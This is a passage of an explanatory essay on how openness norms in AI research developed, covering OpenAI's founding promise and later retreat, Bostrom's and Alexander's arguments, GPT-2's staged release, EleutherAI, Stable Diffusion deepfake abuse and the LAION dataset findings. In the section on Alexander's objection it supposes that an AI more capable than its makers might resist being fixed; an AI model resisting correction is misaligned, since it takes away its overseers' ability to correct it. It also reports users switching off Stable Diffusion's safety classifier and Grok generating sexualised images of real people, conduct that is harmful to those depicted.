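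Self-interest explains the timing better than ideology does. Researchers shared more code after they could get credit for it, and toolkits improved greatly once Google and Facebook had reasons to pay for them. Apple is a good test because it was not known for an ideology of openness. It had kept its AI research secret, and critics said this put off good candidates. In December 2016 its new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced at a conference that Apple's researchers could publish. OpenAI's Sutskever also valued openness partly because it helped with recruiting.

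But hiring gives companies a reason to publish only if scientists care about publishing. Apple had a problem because the people it wanted already saw themselves as part of a community that shares its findings. The scientific norm therefore seems to be the most basic of the three causes, while company interests determined how much money went into open research and what was shared. Citations also fit Merton's account, in which scientists receive recognition in exchange for giving away their findings.

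### What researchers think should be public

Few surveys have asked machine learning researchers directly about openness. The newest, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), collected 2,385 responses from people who had recently taken part in reviewing for major machine learning conferences. Respondents broadly favoured publishing reviews, but worried that reviewers would hold an earlier public rejection against a paper when it was submitted elsewhere. These answers are weak evidence of their views on releasing code or models.

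O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, while 3.9% named the concentration of power. The question wasn't about publication, so the answers don't show whether researchers think open models are dangerous. Only 7.6% of the people invited responded, and all of them had posted papers on arXiv, so they are a poor sample for measuring how many researchers prefer not to share their work.

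In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at the top AI conferences, far more respondents thought authors must always describe their methods than thought they must always release the trained model. A clear majority also wanted laboratories and conferences to review work for potential harm before publishing it.

### What the habit left out

The 2001 letter was about articles, and the 2007 paper called for shared software and data. Neither called for researchers to release trained models, because there was little need. Hinton's students trained their 2012 network in about a week on two video-game graphics cards, and anyone with the paper, the code and ImageNet could train another.

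*Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025), a review of research on AI tools for programming, counts 65 papers that shared code, 57 that shared data and only 15 that shared weights. It suggests that earlier models were so simple that sharing weights was unnecessary, and argues that the cost of large language models has changed this.

Sharing code and data did make AI research easier to reproduce, as the reformers had intended. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes a team's attempt to repeat highly cited AI studies. The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. The comparison covered just 22 studies, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap is large. The team also worried that many newer experiments relied on companies' language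 models whose code and training data outsiders couldn't see.

Companies released some trained models. In 2018 Google published the weights of BERT, a language model that many researchers then fine-tuned. But it didn't publish its search ranking systems, and Facebook didn't publish the systems that chose what people saw in their feeds. Few researchers complained, because the custom of open publication applied to research and these were products.

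DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described its Go-playing programs in *Nature* in 2016 and 2017 but did not release the trained networks, so other people had the method but couldn't play against the programs. Training such a system was also expensive. In 2018, Facebook's researchers rebuilt one of the programs using about 2,000 graphics chips, far more than a university group could normally get, and then released the weights.

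Access to weights has since become more important for ordinary research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, identifies eight ways researchers use AI models. Five require the weights, including compressing a model or training it further on general text, and two more mostly do. Publishing weights can also bring legal duties that publishing a paper doesn't. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns academics who put models on the code-sharing site GitHub that an open source licence won't reliably exempt them from the European Union's AI law.

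## OpenAI's promise of openness and its retreat

Most laboratories published because their scientists expected to, but OpenAI put openness in its name and argued that it would make AI safer. It announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

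The announcement called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reposted that text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. OpenAI's page now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely". The wording may have changed soon after publication, because a critic who quoted the sentence on 17 December also left the word out.

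### Why many AIs seemed safer than one

Musk and Altman explained their thinking to Steven Levy, the journalist who had written down the hacker ethic thirty years before. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". Levy asked whether that would also empower Dr. Evil, and Musk admitted that they had debated the question quite a bit. Their answer, set out as steps, was roughly this:

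1. People are going to build AI more capable than themselves, and nobody can prevent it.
2. If only one organisation has such an AI, nothing can stop it when the AI malfunctions or its owner turns out to be bad.
3. If developers publish their work, many people will have AIs of roughly equal ability.
4. Most people are good, so most of those AIs will help to contain the few in bad hands.
5. Publishing is therefore safer than letting one organisation get there alone.

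The argument is strongest against monopoly. If Google had the only powerful AI and misused it, nobody else would have the means to respond. But the hope of containing bad actors assumes that defending against an AI is about as easy as attacking with one, that owners can control their AIs, and that published research is enough to give an ordinary person an AI as good as Google's. Critics challenged the assumption about control almost immediately. The assumption about published research got much less attention, though it turned out to matter a great deal.

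### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, replied within a week with *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He imagines that the leading thinkers of the 1920s fear one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, though it usually destroys half the planet if the maker gets a detail wrong, and send the instructions to every household.

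He imagines an AI race in which Dr. Good tests her system for years before switching it on, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. Dr. Good's one advantage is that the best researchers may join her, and she would lose it by publishing what they discover. Open publication would therefore let the least careful developer set the pace.

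The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- **Progress is fast.** AI may go from the level of a cow to far beyond people in weeks. Alexander points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons.
- **Control is hard.** Programs do what their authors wrote, which is often not what they meant. Google can fix its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed.
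- **Anyone can run the design.** Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, puts them in his supercomputer and flips the switch.

Alexander grants that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. So he and Altman disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control, and less about what to do in each case.

His evidence for fast progress is suggestive at best. Intelligence evolved without anyone trying to produce it, so the time that took is weak evidence of how quickly engineers could build it. So far AI has improved very quickly, but over years and through a long series of models, with several companies at similar levels. That doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

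He is also too relaxed about concentrated power. He argues that rivals eventually outcompeted Microsoft despite the dominance of Windows, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. But he admits that a government couldn't respond in time if AI improved very suddenly, which is the case he worries about. For that case he argues instead that rule by Google would be bad but extinction would be much worse. That is a fair reason to rank extinction as the greater danger, provided the chance of it isn't tiny.

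### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's view, treated the question more carefully. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas promptly. Neither his definition nor OpenAI's announcement includes trained weights.

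He finds that nearly any increase in openness is good in the short run, because sharing spreads the benefits of existing algorithms at little cost. The gain is small only because researchers already published so much. In the long run, companies may invest less in research if they can't keep the profits, but they have other reasons to invest, such as keeping their skills up to date, selling related services and attracting researchers who want to build a reputation. His best guess is that a laboratory's choice to be more open speeds up progress somewhat, and that this does more good than harm.

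Bostrom is more pessimistic about openness in the long run. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so the leaders end up closer together. Suppose that making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work. A laboratory nine months ahead of its rivals can do the work and still finish first, but one that is a month ahead would finish five months behind a rival that skipped it. The same problem arises if safety makes the system itself slower, and Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one.

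More teams make this worse, because it takes only one to go ahead without precautions. If each of n teams independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 27% for three teams and 88% for twenty. Real teams watch and influence each other, so these figures only illustrate why the number of teams matters.

Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. He is less convinced that many AIs would keep each other in check, because AIs built from the same published design may all share the same flaw, and competition among humans didn't help the other hominid species.

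He also saw that equal access to algorithms would make computing power matter more. He thought computing power was fairly widely spread around the world, but that money could buy more of it and governments could control it to some extent. Openness may therefore strengthen those who are already powerful if AI is limited by hardware, or help a small group if AI is limited by ideas and that group supplies the last one needed.

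A laboratory might try to gain the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and closing later, when the danger is real. Bostrom thinks early openness does little harm, since most of today's findings would have spread anyway before they became dangerous. But he writes that "if a policy of openness is reversible, it cannot serve as a credible commitment," so others have little reason to trust that the laboratory will share its most valuable results.

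Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques almost unambiguously good, and he generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. A post from the Future of Life Institute drew on his paper to propose a similar compromise, with separate decisions about sharing technical details and sharing strategy. Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and he identifies the direction of most effects without estimating their size.

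### What the founders told each other

By the time Bostrom's paper appeared, OpenAI's founders had been privately planning for more than a year to publish their work at first and become closed later. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their messages. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Yet he told Levy in an interview that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The certificate of incorporation was more guarded, and said only that the organisation would seek to open source its technology "when applicable".

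On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that called his approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to Alexander's essay. Early releases of the email hid the sender's name, but the version from the trial, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that he was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind and the rival Musk feared most. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied 48 minutes later that the essay was about a sudden leap in AI. He agreed that if this happened, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit, he wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk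 replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". The body of OpenAI's 2024 post quotes the email but stops just before that remark, which explains why the public promise was so much broader than the private plan. Three days before the launch, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI was offering its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's laboratory. The promise to publish appealed to researchers who could earn far more elsewhere.

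None of this proves that the founders were insincere about openness. When *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Greg Brockman, who ran the technical side, drafted a reply saying that it was, for now, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the reply. But a scientist who had read only the interview with Levy would have expected a more lasting commitment to openness.

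For a while OpenAI published a great deal. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. Openness had worked as intended, but it had also helped the competitor that OpenAI was meant to counterbalance.

Sutskever changed his mind about what progress required. In February 2016 he had written that big clusters of computers helped but ideas from top people mattered more. By June 2017 he thought a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to be competitive. The next month he asked to grow from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and guessed that human-level AI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The non-profit had no realistic way to raise that much.

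After reading that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, Musk wrote that the Chinese government would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to company to government project.

Musk left in February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he had asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and then proposed a merger with his car company, Tesla. In the Charter it adopted that April, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness. OpenAI also acknowledged in the Charter that it would need substantial resources, but didn't give this as a reason to publish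 less.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's warning on 14 February 2019. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs, including a news story about unicorns that spoke English. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, describes how surprising this was. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for one sentence that sounded plausible.

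In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full GPT-2 model and release a much smaller one. It feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, automate fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It then released larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published version | What OpenAI said at the time |
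|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model is too risky to release for now |
| May | 355 million | Chosen partners may study the larger versions |
| 20 August | 774 million | No malicious use found, but five other groups have replicated the full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI called the plan an experiment in responsible disclosure. In computer security, that means reporting a flaw to a program's makers before making it public, so that they can fix it first. OpenSSL's developers, for example, had a fix ready when they announced the Heartbleed bug. No such fix could protect readers from fluent fake text, so the delay could only allow time to study the model and build tools to detect its output.

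VentureBeat reported that other researchers couldn't fully verify or replicate the results, the same problem that machine learning's reformers had described in 2007. Some critics suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and a commenter in the discussion thread *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI* suggested that it was time for OpenAI to change its name. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He said he wasn't ready to decide whether OpenAI should have published, but thought the arguments in favour had received little careful attention.

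The online magazine The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, which called for OpenAI to release the model's weights, and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued against release. A common argument for release was that society had coped with Photoshop once people learned that pictures could be faked. The second essay replied that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

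The Photoshop comparison held up fairly well for GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's August report, notes that the company's partners had found the model's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and very difficult to detect. The worry about what GPT-2 could do was therefore reasonable, but hardly anyone seems to have misused it. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since good fake text is hard to spot. It is also unclear whether the delay helped, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

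The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 was short-lived. Two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of donated computing. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, trained an equivalent model in a day on one rented machine for $672. Withholding a model delays others less when its size, training method and data sources are public, as GPT-2's largely were.

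According to The Decoder, Altman conceded in April 2026 that the fears had turned out to be overblown, but credited the episode with giving rise to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of putting systems into public use in steps. He has a point, since staged release was a sensible precaution with a model that nobody fully understood, and it only made researchers wait nine months. OpenAI next left out the last stage, the release of the full model.

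### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing the design, size and training data mix of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, but it never released the weights. From June, it let selected customers use the model over the internet, and it soon began to charge for this.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing its weights. The income would help pay for research. A service would reach more people, because most organisations couldn't afford to run so large a model themselves. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the service, which it couldn't do with a downloaded copy. All three are true, though high running costs are a reason to offer a service and hardly a reason to withhold the weights. In September 2020 OpenAI also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite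 of open".

With GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its models. The 98-page technical report includes many test results and discusses risks at length, but it gives no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". When The Verge asked about the earlier policy of sharing, Sutskever said, "We were wrong." He thought it made no sense to open source something that would become extremely powerful. He also said that, for the moment, competition was a more important reason for the secrecy than safety.

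Two months later, Altman argued that companies like his could build good guardrails, but that open source development might undermine the effort because users could remove them (Fortune, 2023). In the same conversation, he predicted that people would learn to distrust AI fakes as they had learned to distrust Photoshopped images. Critics had used the same comparison to argue that OpenAI should release GPT-2's weights.

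### Safety, money and competition

OpenAI's reasons explain different parts of the retreat. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold weights, since a scammer needs a working model and can do very little with a description of one. Money is another, because customers won't pay as much for something they can download. Competition is a reason to withhold the method as well as the weights, because rivals with their own chips can use the method to build a better product.

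Fear of misuse best explains GPT-2's delay, since OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time and eventually published the model. Either fear of misuse or money could explain the limits on GPT-3's release. Competition seems to explain why OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size and design, as Sutskever more or less said. Bostrom worried that sharing algorithms would make the AI race closer, which is a safety argument for keeping methods secret. But OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months after its own chatbot, ChatGPT, had sped up that race.

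OpenAI was under financial pressure. A month after it announced GPT-2, it set up a for-profit arm that could take investment but capped investors' returns. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, and could receive up to 100 times its initial investment. Such obligations make it hard for a company to give away its best product. In August 2025 OpenAI published weights again, with the gpt-oss models, but kept its strongest models closed.

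Critics also see a loss of commitment in OpenAI's tax filings. Fortune (2026) reported that the latest filing describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely", which every earlier filing had included. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because the 2018 Charter states the mission in almost the same words as the latest filing and also makes commitments about safety.

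In OpenAI's view, it kept the promise and changed only the method. Its 2024 post points to a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people use, and in June 2026 OpenAI (2026) still listed resisting the consolidation of power as the first of its principles. That is a respectable defence if "open" meant only that many people should benefit. But Altman and Musk had told Levy that many AIs would keep one another in check. A hosted service gives millions of people access to a few models that one company controls, so if that company goes wrong, its customers have no AI of their own to oppose it with.

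### The lawsuit and Alexander's correction

Musk argued that OpenAI had broken its word. In February 2023 he wrote that he had named it "Open" because it was meant to be an open source, non-profit counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023). He sued a year later, and his complaint said OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024).

Altman's words to Levy are good evidence that OpenAI promised openness to the public. They are weaker support for Musk's complaint, because he had answered "Yup" to the plan to share less, approved Brockman's cautious reply to *Wired* and suggested changing course because of China. He was also running a competing AI company by the time he sued. The researchers who accepted lower pay because they expected to publish had a stronger complaint, though many of them became rich from OpenAI's shares.

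The 2026 verdict in Musk v. OpenAI did not decide whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken one, because Musk had missed the time limit for bringing the claims. The emails are probably the trial's most useful contribution to the argument about openness.

In August 2026, Alexander revisited his objection to OpenAI's original plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that he and others objected because they "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak, after which anyone who had it could do everything a leading laboratory could. He now thinks people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it, which worries him less. He is neutral about open weights for now, partly because he thinks the best closed models are about six months ahead, which would leave some time to prepare for dangers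 they reveal.

His 2015 essay suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach superhuman AI by adding another zero to the number of simulated neurons. That was a good guess about how AI would progress, but he wrote as if the extra neurons cost nothing. Sutskever put a figure on that cost in his 2017 emails, and Bostrom had already argued in his paper that computing power would be the main remaining difference between laboratories that shared their algorithms.

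If building advanced AI also takes thousands of chips, both sides of the 2015 argument are weaker. Downloading published research wouldn't let an unscrupulous developer overtake a responsible one, or let ordinary people match Google, so publishing was never going to produce the world of equally capable AIs that Altman described. It mostly helps organisations that already have the money to use the research.

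Alexander's new position is a little too reassuring, because people can fine-tune an open-weight model, and a company with enough chips can learn from a published method and train a successor. His old worry still applies to such companies, and there will be more of them if better methods reduce the computing power that a leading model needs.

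## Open releases from EleutherAI to Llama

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights. In July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to build a copy that anyone could download, and called the group EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group planned in public, so strangers could read along and start helping. Phang and colleagues quote Raymond's rule about bugs and close with the 2001 resignation letter from editors of *Machine Learning*, deliberately placing the group in the traditions of open-source software and open-access publishing.

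### Volunteers with borrowed chips

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3's training text either, so the volunteers began by assembling their own. The Pile, which they released at the end of 2020, holds 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the sources include medical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The Pile also included well over 100,000 books from a pirate library.

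The group then trained a series of models on the Pile. GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, came out in March 2021, followed by GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the volunteers published the training code, the data and a copy of the weights from every thousandth training step, which would count as fully open today. But they never trained a model larger than about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They relied on chips lent by companies, and members often drifted away from projects they had been keen on.

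Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, organised BigScience, a project in which about a thousand researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM, released in July 2022, has 176 billion weights and handles 46 human languages. BigScience was more restrictive than EleutherAI, since people could join its discussions only by invitation and BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses.

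### Would someone else have built it?

Many people thought EleutherAI was being reckless. EleutherAI answered them in a blog post, and its argument from inevitability runs roughly like this:

1. The GPT-3 paper showed that building such a model takes money but no secret knowledge.
2. A few well-funded organisations could do nearly all of the damage, and they can build their own.
3. Withholding a model therefore mostly stops people who would do little harm, including researchers who might make the technology safer.

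EleutherAI said that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital text would keep getting cheaper to produce whether or not his group released a model.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models by the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives dates for DeepMind and for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. These dates help estimate how much time OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-3's weights.

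| Model | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gopher | December 2020 | 7 | Nobody outside DeepMind |
| Meta's OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| BigScience's BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone, but few people could run it |
| Meta's LLaMA, after a leak | March 2023 | 33 | Anyone, including people with an ordinary PC |

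EleutherAI's post cites OpenAI's estimate that it had a lead of about six months at best. That was about right for a rich rival but too short for everyone else. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a comparable model by itself in the two years after GPT-3. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, which fell quickly. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Others were going to build such a model anyway, but withholding GPT-3 delayed most people's access to one by two to three years. Nobody seems to have measured whether society used that time to prepare.

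The argument also supports keeping methods secret, which its proponents didn't want. GPT-NeoX-20B's builders couldn't afford to search for good training settings, so they started from the ones in the GPT-3 paper. If publishing the method did most of the damage, a worried laboratory should withhold its methods too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Leahy had once acted on the opposite view. As a student in Munich in 2019, he built a copy of GPT-2 and said he would publish it, but held it back after talking to OpenAI because he wanted developers to get used to being careful. People who argue that release is inevitable treat other people's choices as fixed, but each group that releases a model for this reason gives the next group another example to cite.

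EleutherAI also limited the argument that withholding models was futile. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Size wouldn't matter if withholding were always futile, so EleutherAI was relying on a separate judgement that GPT-3 had been in use for a while without causing a catastrophe.

### Stable Diffusion

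In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a realistic image. OpenAI withheld the weights and ran the model on its own servers, filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and blocked requests that named celebrities. About four months later, on 22 August, the London start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model of the same kind. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, described the difference from DALL-E: "they released the whole thing".

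Stable Diffusion generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a text description. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich led the work, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits EleutherAI and LAION, a German non-profit that compiles training data, with supporting it. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming PCs had. Hobbyists and artists soon built their own versions of it and tools for it.

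Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a licence that forbade harmful uses, and a classifier that removed unwanted images, with settings users could "readily" adjust. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who had downloaded the model could simply switch the classifier off. One of the paper's seven contributors, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, helped build the open models described above, so the criticism does not come only from opponents of open releases.

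### Sexual images made without consent

People used Stable Diffusion and its successors to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. The descriptions of many variants suggested they were meant for sexual images, though not all were.

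Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found 24,105 sexual images and videos on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. The Stable Diffusion family had produced about 43% of the images, and Wan, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 66.5% of the videos. The people shown were not celebrities in 55.8% of cases, against 4.7% in earlier research, though this comparison overstates the change because the main site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. EleutherAI's argument was weakest on harm to private individuals. Black and colleagues wrote that governments and companies were "overwhelmingly more likely" than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model, but thousands of random individuals did such harm with image models.

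Could the developers have prevented it? Stability AI accidentally ran something like an experiment. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained that the model was useless for explicit pictures, and Stability appears to have dropped the filter for its next major version, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants on Civitai, a popular sharing site, that people had tagged as explicit:

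| Version | Training data | Explicit variants | Explicit variants per ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Barely filtered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Adult images filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not filtered for adult images | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 mostly reflects how few people built on version 2. The ratios imply that it had only about 930 ordinary variants, against roughly 76,000 for version 1. Relative to ordinary variants, filtering cut explicit use by more than half, a much smaller drop than the raw counts suggest. People who wanted explicit pictures could also keep using version 1, since nobody could withdraw it.

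Kamachee and colleagues reject the idea that one unsafe model makes every later safeguard pointless, arguing that making abuse harder reduces it even if some people persist. They are probably right about new kinds of model. When good open-weight video generators arrived, no older model of similar quality was available, so the first developers' choices mattered a lot. The argument from inevitability doesn't account for such choices. Even if someone was bound to release an image generator in 2022, they could have left explicit pictures out of its training data.

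Closed models can cause as much harm. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, found that it would undress people in photographs. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Because xAI had kept the model's weights, it could restrict the feature afterwards, but this control did not help the victims until the company used it.

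### Child abuse material in LAION-5B

Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. When LAION published the list in 2022, it warned that the collection was uncurated and argued that an open dataset would let people investigate dangers that might otherwise go unreported.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of the LAION-5B dataset. He compared fingerprints of its images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, so nobody at Stanford had to look at the pictures. He found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed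 cases amount to about one link in 5.8 million, but anyone who had downloaded all the images probably possessed illegal ones. Thiel thought this material had some influence on what the models could produce, but did not claim it was the main cause.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version (LAION, 2024), after checking the links against more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada and removing 2,236 of them, many probably dead. Researchers now have to state their affiliation to get the data. In the same week, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling this a planned retirement. Thiel praised the new dataset and asked for the other models trained on the old one to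 be withdrawn too. People who already had copies could keep using them.

Defenders of openness can fairly claim that the system worked, since nobody outside OpenAI could have run the same check on DALL-E 2. But the discovery took about 21 months, and by then many people had trained models on the data. 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known of the possibility since 2021. As with OpenSSL, thousands of people used the dataset and few examined it. Volunteers also couldn't have fixed this fault by looking harder, because viewing such images is a crime in most countries and only a few organisations hold the fingerprints. LAION concluded that filters alone aren't reliable enough and that anyone collecting web data should work with those organisations.

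LAION also complained that it learned of the problem from a Bloomberg journalist one day before the report came out, rather than through the responsible disclosure that is usual in computer security. But Stanford had already reported the images' URLs to child protection organisations in the US and Canada, which could get the images taken down at the source.

### Models for researchers outside the laboratories

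EleutherAI's other main argument was that outsiders can't make AI safer without real models to study. Biderman told the US Senate that the group had formed because keeping GPT-3 closed held back research on its abilities, limits and biases.

Black and colleagues could already list studies that earlier public models had made possible. In one, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J could repeat at least 1% of its training data word for word, which matters if the data includes private information or copyrighted books. They could make this estimate because EleutherAI had published the training data as well as the weights. In another, Kevin Meng and colleagues found where language models store certain facts and edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These studies and the later work on fine-tuned Qwen models make the argument from research the better supported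 of the two.

EleutherAI's case for open release is strongest for models somewhat behind the best, which people already know not to be catastrophic. EleutherAI said it needed large models because some abilities appear only at scale, but those models are the most dangerous to release, and it had promised to hold back a sufficiently large one.

Researchers also don't need a model's weights to be public. Meta gave out the weights of OPT-175B only to people who applied, which looked like a sensible compromise, and it tried this again with its next model.

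### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. It reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Researchers could apply for the weights for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta unsuccessfully asked websites to take down copies, and continued to approve researchers' applications.

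Within days of the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. A group at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning the same model to follow instructions, using examples generated with one of OpenAI's models. People outside the big companies had never had anything like LLaMA, and the leak did more to spread open models than BLOOM's legal release. It also showed that a laboratory can't expect a file to stay private after giving it to hundreds of people.

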